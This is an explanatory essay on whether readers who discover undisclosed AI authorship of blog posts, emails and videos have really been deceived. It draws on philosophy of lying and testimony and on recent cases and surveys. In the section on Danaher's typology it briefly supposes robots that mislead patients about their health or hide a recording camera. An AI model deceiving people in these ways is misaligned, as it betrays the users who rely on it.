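# Why readers feel deceived by AI-generated blog posts and videos, and whether that reaction deserves moral weight

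## What readers and viewers object to

Undisclosed AI authorship means publishing text or video without telling the audience that an AI system largely produced it. AI writing spread quickly across the web after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and complaints about undisclosed use spread with it. People who find out afterwards often say they feel lied to. Some say this about work they had enjoyed and whose facts they do not dispute.

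In one much-discussed case, someone signing as "Fyodor" published "Meditations for Phone Addicts", an essay about smartphones in the style of Dostoevsky, on the newsletter platform Substack. The essay has 24,731 likes, according to the newsletter directory Reletter's entry *Dostoevsky's blog*. In December 2025 the critic Ted Gioia included it in his annual list of favourite longform writing, The Honest Broker's *The Best Online Articles of 2025* (2025). A reader, Ruth Gaskovski, then commented that AI had written it. Gioia thanked her and removed it, saying he did not want it there even if the machine had trained on Dostoevsky, one of his five favourite novelists.

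In The Algorithmic Bridge's *I Liked the Essay. Then I Found Out It Was AI*, Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes recommending an essay to his readers before learning that it was AI-written. He had published a guide to the signs of AI writing only the week before. When he reread the essay, he found the signs at once, including a flat contrast and a run of three phrases with the longest at the end. He still liked the opening paragraph, and he was not sure whether the news should change how much he valued the essay or the pleasure he had taken in it. He compared the matter to food, saying that he didn't know where his rice came from and didn't much mind that his oranges came from somewhere other than his grandmother's orchard. He was more troubled by not having known about the AI at the time than by having enjoyed an AI-written piece.

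His readers disagreed about the essay. One commenter at The Algorithmic Bridge called it probably the best they had read that year, and said they wanted to hate it but couldn't. Another argued that if the human who prompted the machine counts as the creator, then that person intended to deceive. A third thought the orchard was the wrong comparison, since fruit from a stranger's orchard still grew on a tree, and that it would be better to ask whether one minds an orange synthesised in a laboratory.

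Fyodor had not entirely hidden the AI's role, however. The newsletter's description calls it a collaboration between human thought and artificial intelligence, and Gaskovski's comment on Gioia's list quoted an About page that mentions the AI's contributions. Romero admitted to a commenter that he had never checked the bio. Gaskovski had also missed the disclosure on first reading. The blogger jonah, in *Should we take advice from AI?*, quotes an account by her husband, Peco, who wrote that she took the author for a real person, was moved, and then felt "creeped out" when she learned the truth. He wrote that the discovery "felt violating".

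People object more bluntly when the AI-generated text is a private email. Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, said of emails that startup founders had signed but a machine had written, "It feels like being lied to, and who would stand for that?" The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted the remark on his weblog on 26 May 2026, and a report by the news site The Decoder also attributes it to Graham. Graham recognises these emails by a "hard-hitting journalistic style" that no founder used before, and he has never knowingly finished reading one. He thinks less of the senders, who he believes are trying to trick him and either cannot write well unaided or think they cannot. The author Ian Leslie (2026) uses an email signature that certifies his own messages as entirely human and warns people who send any other kind not to expect a reply.

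Graham feels lied to even though he isn't deceived. He recognizes the machine's style and stops reading. This suggests that people who feel lied to are reacting to what the sender tried to do, as well as to any false belief they end up with.

The most recent case is also the least settled. In *We Got Hosed* (3 December 2026), the editors of The Martello Journal, a literary journal, apologised for publishing a piece that they were "now very confident" AI had generated. Three days earlier, anonymous tipsters had sent them an analysis of one contributor's stories, poems and website. The editors then ran the contributor's Martello piece through two AI detectors, and both flagged it every time. The contributor denies using AI and suggested that a grammar checker might have set off the detectors, but could not show the editors any notes or drafts. The editors have withheld the contributor's name,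 and they are leaving the piece up, partly because their submission guidelines had never prohibited AI.

Since the accusation remains disputed, the apology is better evidence of how the editors felt than of what the contributor did. The piece touched on AI, and the editors think they overlooked the piece's flaws because it agreed with them so pleasantly. They found this the scariest part of the episode.

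### How much of the work the machine does

"Written by AI" can describe very different amounts of machine work, and people who argue about it often have different amounts in mind.

The lightest use of AI is research help, as when a blogger asks a chatbot to explain the historical allusions in an old novel and then writes the post alone. Proofreading changes the wording, but only superficially. *When AI writing feels like lying (and when it doesn't)*, from the investment firm Brighteye's newsletter, discloses that AI edits and polishes the text in this way, while the writers come up with all the ideas and analysis. Heavy editing goes further. The blogger Tomasz Tunguz (2026) puts ampersands and invented words in his posts as signs of sincerity, and then, he writes, "AI edits it all". Readers increasingly ask him whether a machine wrote the post. Tunguz once had a human editor, and he wonders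 whether that was any different.

When people draft from notes, they supply the substance and the model writes the sentences. Graham's founders probably work this way, since a chatbot has no information about how a young company is doing unless someone provides it. Fyodor may work this way too, or may rely on the model more. According to Romero's account of the bio, the AI writes and Fyodor polishes, but it isn't clear how much he gives it to start with. In wholesale generation, the person doesn't even supply notes. *On feeling deceived when receiving (non-labeled) LLM-generated messages*, a short essay posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, gives a painful example (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). Someone writes to their partner about a matter important to them, and the partner pastes the message into a chatbot and asks it to write the reply.

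Readers usually object to AI drafting or generating whole pieces, and most of all to text that is then sent or published under a human name. According to The Decoder, Graham accepts AI used in the right way. Even the Martello editors, who say they hate generative AI in art, could not decide whether grammar checkers, research or translation would be objectionable. Heavy editing falls between these uses, and people disagree about it, as Tunguz's inbox shows. The GitHub essay concedes that when a writer should add a label is subjective, but its author minds unlabelled messages more the more personal they are, and advises disclosing AI use when in doubt.

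This scale mostly tracks who wrote the sentences, but AI can also contribute knowledge and ideas. In *Revenge of the Dilettantes*, Venkatesh Rao (2025) credits ChatGPT with knowledge, ideas and the name of the central concept in one of his posts, and he thinks he could not have written any version of it without AI. He tells his readers this and keeps such posts separate from the ones he calls "handcrafted". His readers therefore have little reason to feel tricked, even though AI contributed a lot to the post.

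In video, too, a machine can do nearly all the drawing while a person still answers for the result. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a method that spread in autumn 2026, in which a language model writes a program that draws every frame of an animated explainer. The paper's team has made professional short videos for more than ten years and now makes three to five a day. Its first author personally checks each one and takes responsibility for the content.

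*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of the web pages automated crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on more than five million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrects for AI detectors' mistakes. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. It is highest, at 27.5 percent, on the sites that other sites link to least, which include small businesses and personal pages, compared with 11.6 percent on the most central sites.

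At the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, finding significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24 percent is better, because they combined two detectors and adjusted for both false alarms and misses, whereas Pew reported the share of pages that a single detector flagged. But the 24 percent includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised, as well as an unknown number that carried a label, so the share with undisclosed AI authorship must be smaller, by an unknown margin. For video, *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up the counts that six providers publish and arrives at about 6.2 billion generated videos a year, though many of them may never have reached an audience.

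### Four complaints

People who are angry about AI content tend to voice several complaints together. Graham, for example, says within a few sentences that the senders can't write and that they are trying to trick him. One way to separate the complaints is to ask what would resolve each one.

Sometimes readers and viewers complain that the work is bad. They call it "slop", the common word for low-quality machine-made material, and better work would resolve their complaint. One of Romero's commenters argued that slop is slop and quality is quality, however it is produced. But poor quality can't be the only problem with the Fyodor essay, which Gioia had ranked among the best of the year. Romero did see clichés on his second reading that he had missed on his first. It is hard to tell from one case whether he was reading more accurately the second time or only more sourly, and experimenters have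 since studied how a label changes people's judgement.

Readers also object when the work contains false claims. Chatbots make things up, and a reader who repeats an invented quotation has good reason to complain. A correction would resolve that complaint, as it would if a careless human had made the error. The objection barely applies to the Fyodor essay, which is about dread and silence and makes few factual claims.

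Some people object to the use of generative AI itself, even when it is disclosed. The Martello editors argue that it consumes the labour of real artists, threatens their survival with a marketable imitation, enriches a small class of owners and cuts its users off from the joy of making something. Only leaving AI out would satisfy them, because a story labelled as AI-written would still come from the same system. Gioia's reversal seems to rest on a similar objection. His note does not accuse Fyodor of lying, and Romero, judging from Gioia's known views, assumes that Gioia dropped the essay because AI wrote it, not because he had come to think it poor. The best-known episode in this debate may therefore be a weak example of someone feeling deceived.

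The remaining complaint is that the work's origin was hidden. "Origin" means who or what produced a work and by what process, as distinct from what the work says or shows. A clear label, placed early enough for the reader to see it, would fully resolve this complaint. Romero's unease at not having known and Gaskovski's shock are both complaints about hidden origin. The GitHub essay tries to explain such reactions. Besides taking in a message's facts, people infer what the sender feels, how the sender regards them and what the sender wants from them. If the supposed sender did not write the words, those inferences have no basis, and the recipient may be left with what the essay calls "a false feeling of connectedness".

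These objections can strengthen one another. Someone who refuses to read AI writing because of how companies build AI has an extra reason to resent a hidden origin, since a label would have let them avoid the work. But the objections can also occur separately. Graham doesn't object to AI as such but still feels lied to, and work that is bad, mistaken or exploitative can be honestly labeled. Only the complaint about hidden origin is a charge that somebody misled the audience.

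That charge raises three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the audience was deceived. In the ordinary sense, to deceive is to intentionally cause or sustain a belief that one knows to be false. A founder who signs a chatbot's email seems to fit that definition, but it is much less clear that Fyodor does, given his candid About page. The second is whether the feeling is evidence that something matters. Gaskovski's sense of violation may have been a response to a real loss, such as the loss of contact with another person, or it may have been only surprise, since people also recoil from harmless things. The third is whether the feeling counts even if it is evidence of nothing, as distress that a publisher could have spared its readers with one line at the top of the page.

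## When hiding AI authorship counts as deception

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

People who feel lied to by an unlabelled AI post are usually using the word "lie" loosely. James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), says that on the most widely accepted definition, to lie is to state something you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Lying in this sense requires a statement, so a "lie of omission" isn't a lie. A founder who signs an email written by a chatbot doesn't lie about who wrote it unless the email mentions the subject.

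A true statement can also cause a false belief. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That's true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary hasn't lied, but if John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him. The traditional definition of deceiving covers only intentionally causing a belief one knows to be false, and a common amendment adds intentionally sustaining such a belief. Deceiving, unlike lying, has to succeed, so the founders who send Paul Graham chatbot emails have at most tried to deceive him.

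In a 1977 paper, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception much more broadly. They held that people can deceive by omission, by letting a false belief form or continue, as well as by causing one. On their view, a parent who doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus is deceiving the child. They also counted keeping someone from learning a truth, as when a person hides part of the newspaper so that a friend won't read about a distant earthquake. Mahon doubts that this is deception, since the friend is left ignorant but doesn't come to believe anything false.

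Philosophers also disagree about whether deception must be intentional, and this matters more for AI authorship. Chisholm and Feehan thought that people could deceive without meaning to. Mahon gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects the talk to be about C. S. Lewis. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. He and many others would say that Steffi only misled Paul, because they think misleading, unlike deceiving, can be unintentional.

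Some philosophers find a middle position in biology. A predatory firefly that copies another species' mating flash deceives its prey without intending to, because the flash's function is to fool them. A website could deceive in the same way if its owner puts a friendly byline on machine text because such pages earn money, without ever considering that they earn it because readers take the byline for a person. Still, intention seems worth requiring for the charge that angry readers make, because "you lied to me" is a complaint about what someone was trying to do. An owner who never thought about what readers would believe is guilty of something closer to carelessness.

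### The charge, claim by claim

Suppose a model writes nearly all of a blog post and a publisher runs it without a label. A critic who says the publisher deceived a reader has to show that the reader falsely believed a person wrote the post and was entitled to the truth. The critic also has to show that the publisher knew the belief was false, caused or sustained it, and intended or at least foresaw doing so.

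Many readers may have no belief about authorship. Someone who looks up how to descale a kettle wants to know how much vinegar to use and doesn't picture a writer. But people do seem to form beliefs about writers without noticing. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email and to judge its sender. Some were told that the sender had written it alone, some that AI had generated it, some that it could be either, and some were told nothing about its origin. Those told nothing judged the sender almost exactly as favourably as those told that the sender had written it alone. Those told that AI had generated it judged the sender much more harshly.

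The uninformed group may not have consciously thought "a human wrote this", but they drew conclusions about the sender's character that they would probably have dropped if they had known of AI use, and those conclusions are beliefs. The result applies best to writing that seems to come from a particular person, so it has little bearing on the kettle page.

A publisher can also say that the reader's belief that a person wrote the piece is true, or true enough, because a person chose the topic, supplied notes, threw out bad drafts and fixed the ending. How well this defence works depends on what readers think authorship involves. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people short descriptions of reading and writing situations and asked whether the writer needed to disclose AI use. People thought disclosure more necessary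 when AI text went directly into the finished piece and when the writer could not have replaced the AI's contribution with their own work. The amount of effort the writer put in made no significant difference. If readers think about authorship in the same way, a weekend of careful prompting doesn't make someone the author of sentences they didn't write. Light AI editing of a person's own writing, however, leaves the reader's belief mostly true.

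Sometimes the publisher doesn't know that AI wrote a piece. If the accusation against The Martello Journal's contributor is correct, the journal's editors passed on a false belief that they held themselves, and only the contributor deceived anybody. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the publisher has deliberately avoided finding out. Mahon describes Carson's broader definition of deception, under which deceivers need not believe that what they convey is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. Under this definition, a man who doesn't know whether a bridge is safe but persuades a woman that it is deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Similarly, a site can deceive its readers if it buys cheap articles in bulk, presents them as the work of staff writers and deliberately avoids asking how they were written.

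A publisher that adds a made-up byline or stock portrait can't claim that it merely left alone the reader's assumption of a human author. That defence, the most natural one for a publisher, is stronger when the page has neither. Carson argues that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation that someone will provide it. His example, which Mahon discusses in a review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money but doesn't mention it. The client concludes that no further savings are possible. A publisher's silence would be deceptive on the same grounds only if readers could similarly count on being told about AI.

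Mahon objects that even a clear expectation doesn't prove an intention to deceive. The adviser might be lazy, and a publisher might want only traffic or think labels ugly. The best reply is to ask why the publisher keeps quiet. Fang and colleagues cite research in which writers hide their AI use because they fear that readers will think less of the work or of them. A writer with that motive intends readers to hold a false belief, because hiding the AI use works only while they hold it. A publisher who wouldn't mind readers knowing, and who just never added a label, has no such intention, but may still foresee that some readers will assume a human wrote the work. Whether foresight alone is enough for deception depends on how strictly one takes "intentionally", and it seems clearer to say that this publisher misleads readers and may be to blame for it.

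The remaining question is whether readers are entitled to know. They have no general right to a full account of how an author works, including how many drafts an essay went through or whether the author's spouse suggested the title. Most acts of deception count as deception whether or not the person deceived had a right to the truth. A householder who sends a burglar to the wrong room deceives him, and the burglar's lack of a right to the truth affects only whether the householder did wrong. But deception by omission means letting someone form or keep a false belief by withholding a fact that one had a duty to give, so a publisher who had no such duty and only kept quiet hasn't deceived anybody.

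Fang and colleagues found that people judging as readers thought disclosing AI use more necessary than people judging as writers did. They also cite a Trusting News survey of more than 6,000 news readers, in which 93.8 percent wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. On Carson's account, a widely shared and well-known expectation can turn silence into deception, though wanting a fact doesn't in itself create a right to it. The duty to disclose is much firmer if a reader asks directly or the writer has made a promise, such as a newsletter's offer of its writer's own reflections. Writers are poor judges of when they have this duty. When the writer in the study's story let the AI take the lead, people judging as readers thought disclosure more necessary, whereas those judging as writers thought it less so.

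### Notes, eulogies and spelling bees

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher proposed a way of sorting deceptions that helps identify what readers of AI text get wrong. Because people dispute whether robots have intentions, he defined deception without them. On his definition, a robot deceives when it gives a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and when this serves an ulterior end, which may belong to the company behind the robot.

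Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. External state deception misrepresents the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might give patients a false impression of their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. Superficial state deception falsely suggests that the robot has a capacity or feeling. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity the robot does have, as when it turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. Danaher thinks hidden state deception is the most serious kind and calls it betrayal.

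Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, apply these categories to people. Someone uses ChatGPT to tidy up their meeting notes, a colleague praises how clear the notes are, and the note-taker doesn't mention the AI. The colleague believes that the note-taker can write clear notes, which may be true, and that they showed this ability in these notes, which is false. Sahebi and Montefiore classify this as an external state deception because the false belief is about what happened rather than what the note-taker can do.

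In their second example, your mother's best friend gives a heartfelt eulogy at her funeral, and you later discover that AI wrote all of it. The friend may well have loved your mother, as you believed, but you were wrong to take the eulogy as a demonstration of that love. So people can deceive others about a piece of writing even when they sincerely mean every word. Sahebi and Montefiore argue that people who present a text as their own signal both that they endorse it and that they wrote it. This explains why "but I agree with all of it" sounds like a weak defence.

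Danaher's argument about superficial state deception doesn't apply to the friend. He argues that it is usually not deception at all, because outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states. If a robot consistently acts as though it cares about you, you have no better test of whether it does. But whether the friend wrote the eulogy is a question about an ordinary event, and her browser history could settle it. For external state deception, Danaher says that robots should follow whatever ethical rules apply to humans. If Sahebi and Montefiore have classified their cases correctly, then we can judge undisclosed AI authorship by the usual rules about honesty, without a new theory about machines.

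Those rules allow exceptions. Sahebi and Montefiore hold that a deception can be objectionable and still permissible, because the real reason against it can be outweighed by other considerations. The tidied notes are permissible because so little depends on them. The eulogy is more serious, but perhaps the friend was too grief-stricken to finish a speech in time without AI, in which case using it without saying so might be the right choice. On this view, the listeners would still have some reason to complain, because the friend's good reason doesn't make their belief true.

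Sahebi and Montefiore's spell-checker example shows how much depends on the setting. Hardly anyone minds undisclosed spell-checking, since being a good speller isn't important in most situations. But a spelling bee tests that skill, and other people there rely on the belief that the contestant did the spelling. Sahebi and Montefiore therefore say that what counts as trivial changes with social norms, and that withholding the information is wrong "if people deserve to have such information".

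That condition makes their verdict on the notes look too strict. They describe deceiving as trying to get someone to believe what you know is false, and a person who fails to correct a compliment isn't obviously trying to do anything. A simpler explanation is that the note-taker didn't owe anyone a list of tools, so staying silent wasn't deception. The answer would change if the colleague were using those notes to decide whom to promote. A note-taker who replied "thanks, I wrote them all myself" would be lying in either case.

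### An invented author, an unsigned guide and a signed essay

Suppose a health site runs machine-written articles under the name of a nurse who doesn't exist, with a generated portrait and a biography that mentions twenty years on the wards. This is an easy case because the publisher knows the biography is false and wants readers to believe it. That makes it a lie, even if every reader sees through it. Readers who believe it have also been given false evidence. The publisher can't claim that it merely failed to mention AI, and the biography is a lie whether or not readers have a general right to know about AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) found Amazon reviewers making this sort of complaint about books, including that an "author doesn't exist".

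A pen name alone is different, because it hides which person wrote something without offering false credentials. "Fyodor" is closer to a pen name, because a reader could take the signature as a tribute to Dostoevsky and the About page mentioned the AI. Danaher suggests asking whose motives any deceptive signal really serves. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for another man to send. In the nurse's case, the signal serves a company that uses a caring face to get clicks.

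An unsigned guide to buying a kettle, written without an "I", is at the other extreme. Its readers probably never think about who wrote it. The Blog Herald's *AI can produce a blog post in seconds*, an editorial from a trade publication for bloggers, argues that such readers are unlikely to feel deceived because they came for an answer and got one. The publication has an interest in saying so and the editorial cites no study of readers' feelings, but the analysis above supports the conclusion. If the reader has no belief about the author and the publisher does nothing to create one, the charge of deception fails.

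The charge of deception holds if a guide says "we tested twelve kettles" when nobody did. The Blog Herald draws the line at contexts where readers have reason to expect human judgement, expertise or accountability, and gives a claim to have tested a product as an example. The deception in that case is about the testing, so a human who invented the tests would be just as guilty.

The personal essay under a real name is the hardest of the three. Suppose a woman gives a model two pages of notes about her father's death, and it produces a moving essay, which she publishes as her own. Her father did die and every event in the essay took place, so no sentence in it is a lie. But readers will assume that she chose the words and that they reflect how she grieves, which is largely false. If she stays quiet to maintain that belief, she deceives readers much as Mary deceives John, by using true statements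 to suggest a false conclusion. The eulogy is a close parallel, except that a stranger reading a blog has a weaker claim on the writer than a grieving child has on a family friend.

Her defence is that people have long published ghostwritten work under their own names, so a byline may indicate less about who wrote a piece than readers suppose. Whether this defence succeeds depends on what bylines conventionally mean. It is stronger if the model only edited her draft, and much weaker if the model made up a bedside conversation and she left it in.

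### If readers come to expect AI

All of this depends on readers expecting a human author. If they come to assume that posts are AI-generated unless told otherwise, an unlabelled AI post will create no false belief about who wrote it, and not disclosing the AI will be no more deceptive than not disclosing a spell-checker. Carson describes a similar case in business, where two hardened negotiators each say "that is the highest I can go". Each knows that the other routinely misstates his limits, and each knows that the other knows. On Carson's account, neither is lying, because neither is vouching for the truth of what he says.

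The argument is sound, but it depends on readers expecting AI use, and they have been slow to do so. Zhu and Molnar set out how a reader who weighed the odds would judge a sender. If *H* is the impression of a sender known to have written the message, *A* is the impression of one known to have used AI, and *p* is the chance that AI was involved, the impression under uncertainty should be (1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × *A*. With *p* at 24 percent, roughly the share of web pages that contained AI text in August 2026, a reader's opinion should fall about a quarter of the way from *H* to *A*. In the experiment, people who heard nothing about AI showed no such drop, and even those reminded of the possibility were still too generous. Yet 46 percent of the participants admitted having used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Molnar, writing for the University of Michigan, reports that in two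 experiments with more than 1,300 people, most again did not even consider that a personal message might be AI-generated.

Suspicion of AI authorship has grown in some places. Dibia used a language model to score 863 critical Amazon reviews, of one to three stars, for 78 bestsellers in early 2026. Only 4.4 percent suggested that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1 percent for books about generative AI, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews, and no other category exceeded 6 percent. Suspicion is most likely to appear in critical reviews, so most book buyers probably still don't assume that AI wrote a book, or at least don't complain about it.

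Expectations will probably keep shifting unevenly like this, so some readers won't have adjusted. The cynical negotiators can bluff each other because both expect it, but the same bluff can deceive a first-time house buyer. A blogger writes for both kinds of reader at once. If the blogger knows that many of them still take a warm first-person post for a person's own words, and counts on it, the sophistication of the others is no excuse. Publishers can't write for the most credulous person imaginable, though, and they may ignore an assumption once it becomes rare enough. Repeated violations do sometimes change norms, but that doesn't excuse the violations that changed them. There is therefore something suspect about publishers who hide AI use until readers stop trusting bylines and then cite that distrust to show that they are hiding nothing.

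If readers assumed by default that writers use AI, much of the harm would fall on those who don't. Someone who spent a month writing an essay unaided and didn't say so would leave readers believing she had used AI. Nobody would accuse her of deceiving them, even though she could have corrected the mistake in one line. She doesn't want them to be wrong, and she gains nothing from it.

To get credit for her work, she would have to declare it, as Ian Leslie already does in his email signature, and readers would have to take her word. Anyone can copy such a declaration, so publishers who now deceive by keeping quiet would have to lie outright to get the same effect. Honest writers would meanwhile face doubts they can't easily answer. As Dibia points out, named authors come under suspicion, rightly or wrongly, and some of the reviewers he studied seem to use "AI-generated" just as an insult for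 formulaic writing.

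## What a name and the word "I" tell the reader

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) that a reader who thinks a person wrote an AI-written post has lost most of what makes other people's writing worth reading, even if every sentence in the post is true. Testimony here means telling someone something and offering one's own word as a reason to believe it. A witness in court gives testimony, and so does a friend who says that the new dentist is gentle.

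### The mind behind the words

With one missing step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. When people read what others write, they care about the words, but they care at least as much about the thinking that produced them.
2. As of 2025, text from a large language model has no such thinking behind it.
3. So it can't do the job in communication that human writing does.
4. Someone who publishes a text as if a person had written it invites readers to rely on it for that job.
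5. So people shouldn't publish model-written text as if a person had written it, and readers would be unwise to read it that way.

Benson-Tilsen's own summary leaves out the step about inviting readers to rely on the text, but the argument needs that step to reach any conclusion about what publishers should do. A screwdriver can't do a hammer's job either, but a shop that sells screwdrivers does wrong only if it sells them as hammers.

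He considers an obvious objection. Suppose two people think in quite different ways but publish exactly the same text. The reader sees only the text, so how could the difference matter? He answers that the process that produced a text affects how we interpret it and how we want to deal with the person who published it. Imagine that two neighbours each send you the message "the bridge is closed". One has just turned back at the barrier, and the other is guessing because it rained all night. If you knew this, you would change your route for the first neighbour but not for the second.

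Readers want, in part, to learn how the writer thinks. Benson-Tilsen would rather read a clumsy or even literally false attempt at an interesting idea than a smooth paragraph from a model, because he can often work out what the person was struggling to say. Readers also keep a rough record of whom to believe about what. They may trust one friend about mathematics and another about handling emotions, and they trust a person less after a few bad mistakes. This record is useless if writers can disown their errors by saying a chatbot wrote that part.

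Readers also want to be able to ask the writer questions. In one of Benson-Tilsen's examples, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their stories from Eve, David has one source rather than two, and he can find this out only by asking them. Benson-Tilsen thinks model-written text is mostly a summary of near-consensus that can't be traced back to anyone. A chatbot that searches the web can now supply links, which helps with the tracing, but a link doesn't explain why the person who published the post believed what it says.

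### Giving one's word

The philosopher Richard Moran's theory of testimony explains why it matters who is speaking. *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement, and argues that a speaker who tells you something gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. If you see your host walk to the fridge, obviously to get another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it. If your host tells you there is beer in the fridge, you can also complain to them if there isn't any.

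The philosopher Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's book *The Exchange of Words*, describes the account as three intentions. A speaker who tells a listener something intends the listener to gain this special kind of reason to believe it. She also intends the listener to recognise that she is openly and freely taking responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a right to complain if she can't make good on it. Finally, she intends that recognition to be part of why the listener has the reason. Paul Grice's older theory requires only that she intend the listener to believe her, partly because the listener recognises that intention. It doesn't require her to take responsibility for the truth of what she says.

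In print, a name identifies the person who has taken on this responsibility, and the word "I" marks the claims that rest on that person's own experience or judgement. Moran thinks that only the person addressed has the right to complain, but that anyone who overhears gains the same reason to believe. Peter Graham compares this to speed limits, which only the police can enforce but which give every driver a reason to expect others not to go much faster. Readers don't get this kind of reason to believe a post if no one has taken responsibility for it.

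Moran also distinguishes being sincere in believing what you say from being sincere in presenting yourself as having good reasons for it. Suppose a blogger publishes an AI-generated account of a new drug without checking it, because it sounds right. She believes every word, so she is sincere in the ordinary sense. But she doesn't have good reasons for what she published, and readers who took her word were relying on her to have them.

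Peter Graham thinks Moran has described one kind of telling and mistaken it for the central kind. Small children tell us where their toys are without guaranteeing anything, and people hedge. He says that how often speakers give real assurances is an empirical question. His caution is fair for blogs, because many human bloggers post opinions they would never defend. Their readers lose less if a machine wrote the post instead. Moran's argument applies best to writers whom readers trust on a subject and to claims that readers can't check.

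Most theories of testimony imply that a machine can't testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this to assumptions that a testifier must have intentions, be open to judgement as a responsible agent, and be someone we can trust and not merely rely on. A bridge can't betray us, so we only rely on it. Yet people constantly learn from machines, as when a navigation system tells a driver that a road has closed. Freiman proposes the term "AI-testimony" for such cases, provided no other human is directly involved in generating or delivering the message.

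An unlabelled blog post doesn't meet that condition, since a person chose to publish it and put a name on it. The reader is therefore in a worse position than the driver, who knows the voice is a machine's and has some idea how often such machines are wrong. The reader is judging the reliability of the person in the byline, which may have nothing to do with the reliability of the text.

### Longbows and crossbows

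The value of some writing seems not to depend on whether a person wrote it. An old comparison, usually credited to Francis Bacon but possibly the chemist Robert Boyle's, likens testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to a bolt from a crossbow, which hits equally hard whoever shoots it. Samuel Johnson used the comparison to tell a man who ignored barristers because they were paid to speak that he had to consider their arguments if they were good. By the same reasoning, an argument from a chatbot is as good as the same argument from a person.

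A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay compared two hypothetical posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Anyone can easily verify the counterexample. The second post collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If both posts turned out to be a model's work, in the commenter's view, the number would be worth as much as before but the veterans' accounts would be worth nothing. The commenter added that this difference doesn't depend on whether readers can tell that a model wrote the posts.

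A recipe falls between the two. Anyone can test it by cooking it, but that takes ingredients and an evening, and people who pick a recipe online usually assume that somebody has made the dish before. Most essays are also mixtures. An essay arguing for a housing policy may rest on figures that no reader will look up. Readers can judge the reasoning without knowing who wrote it, but they rely on someone having checked the figures. Benson-Tilsen observes that most of what we hear from one another is at least fairly hard to verify for ourselves. If he is right, the exception for checkable text is real but small.

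Some philosophers would apply the crossbow principle to whole papers. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt imagine that Bob wakes to find he has written an excellent philosophy paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal with a cover letter explaining what happened. They think the journal should publish it because journals exist to spread excellent philosophy, and should do the same if Bob had produced it by dropping his laptop down the stairs. They conclude that journals should strongly consider excellent papers by AI.

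This is the best case for judging the text and ignoring its origin, but Eva and colleagues don't defend hiding the origin. Bob is honest about how he wrote the paper. Under their proposed rules, an AI paper would be submitted as an AI paper, and at least one human sponsor would have to check its citations and vouch for it, so that someone is accountable for it.

Even when readers can check an argument for themselves, they have to trust that checking it will be worth their time. Raymond Arnold, a moderator of LessWrong, the forum that hosts Benson-Tilsen's essay, raised this point under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, another moderator's announcement of posting rules partly inspired by that essay. Arnold worries less about false "I" statements than about what people imply by posting at all. He thinks they vouch that each statement is interesting and adds something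 worthwhile to a wider conversation, whether or not it is their own opinion.

Arnold's version covers text that contains no "I" and doesn't rely on the reader's trust, such as a proof or an unsigned guide. It also requires less of the publisher, who must have read the text and thought it worth a stranger's time, but needn't have written it or agree with it. Someone who carefully selects and edits AI text can honestly vouch for it in this sense, but a site that generates five hundred articles overnight can't, because nobody there has read them.

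### Standing behind words you didn't write

People can testify in words that someone else wrote. Lawyers often draft a witness's sworn statement, and once the witness has read and signed it, the court treats it as her evidence. A blogger might likewise say that she has reviewed the model's draft, believes it and takes responsibility for it.

Neel Nanda, who researches AI safety at Google DeepMind, defended something close to this in the LessWrong discussion. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording and samples of his past writing to Google's Gemini model, asks it to preserve his voice, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He had written several popular posts with substantial help from a model, and he feared that the new rules would make him label them in a way that would lead readers to skip them.

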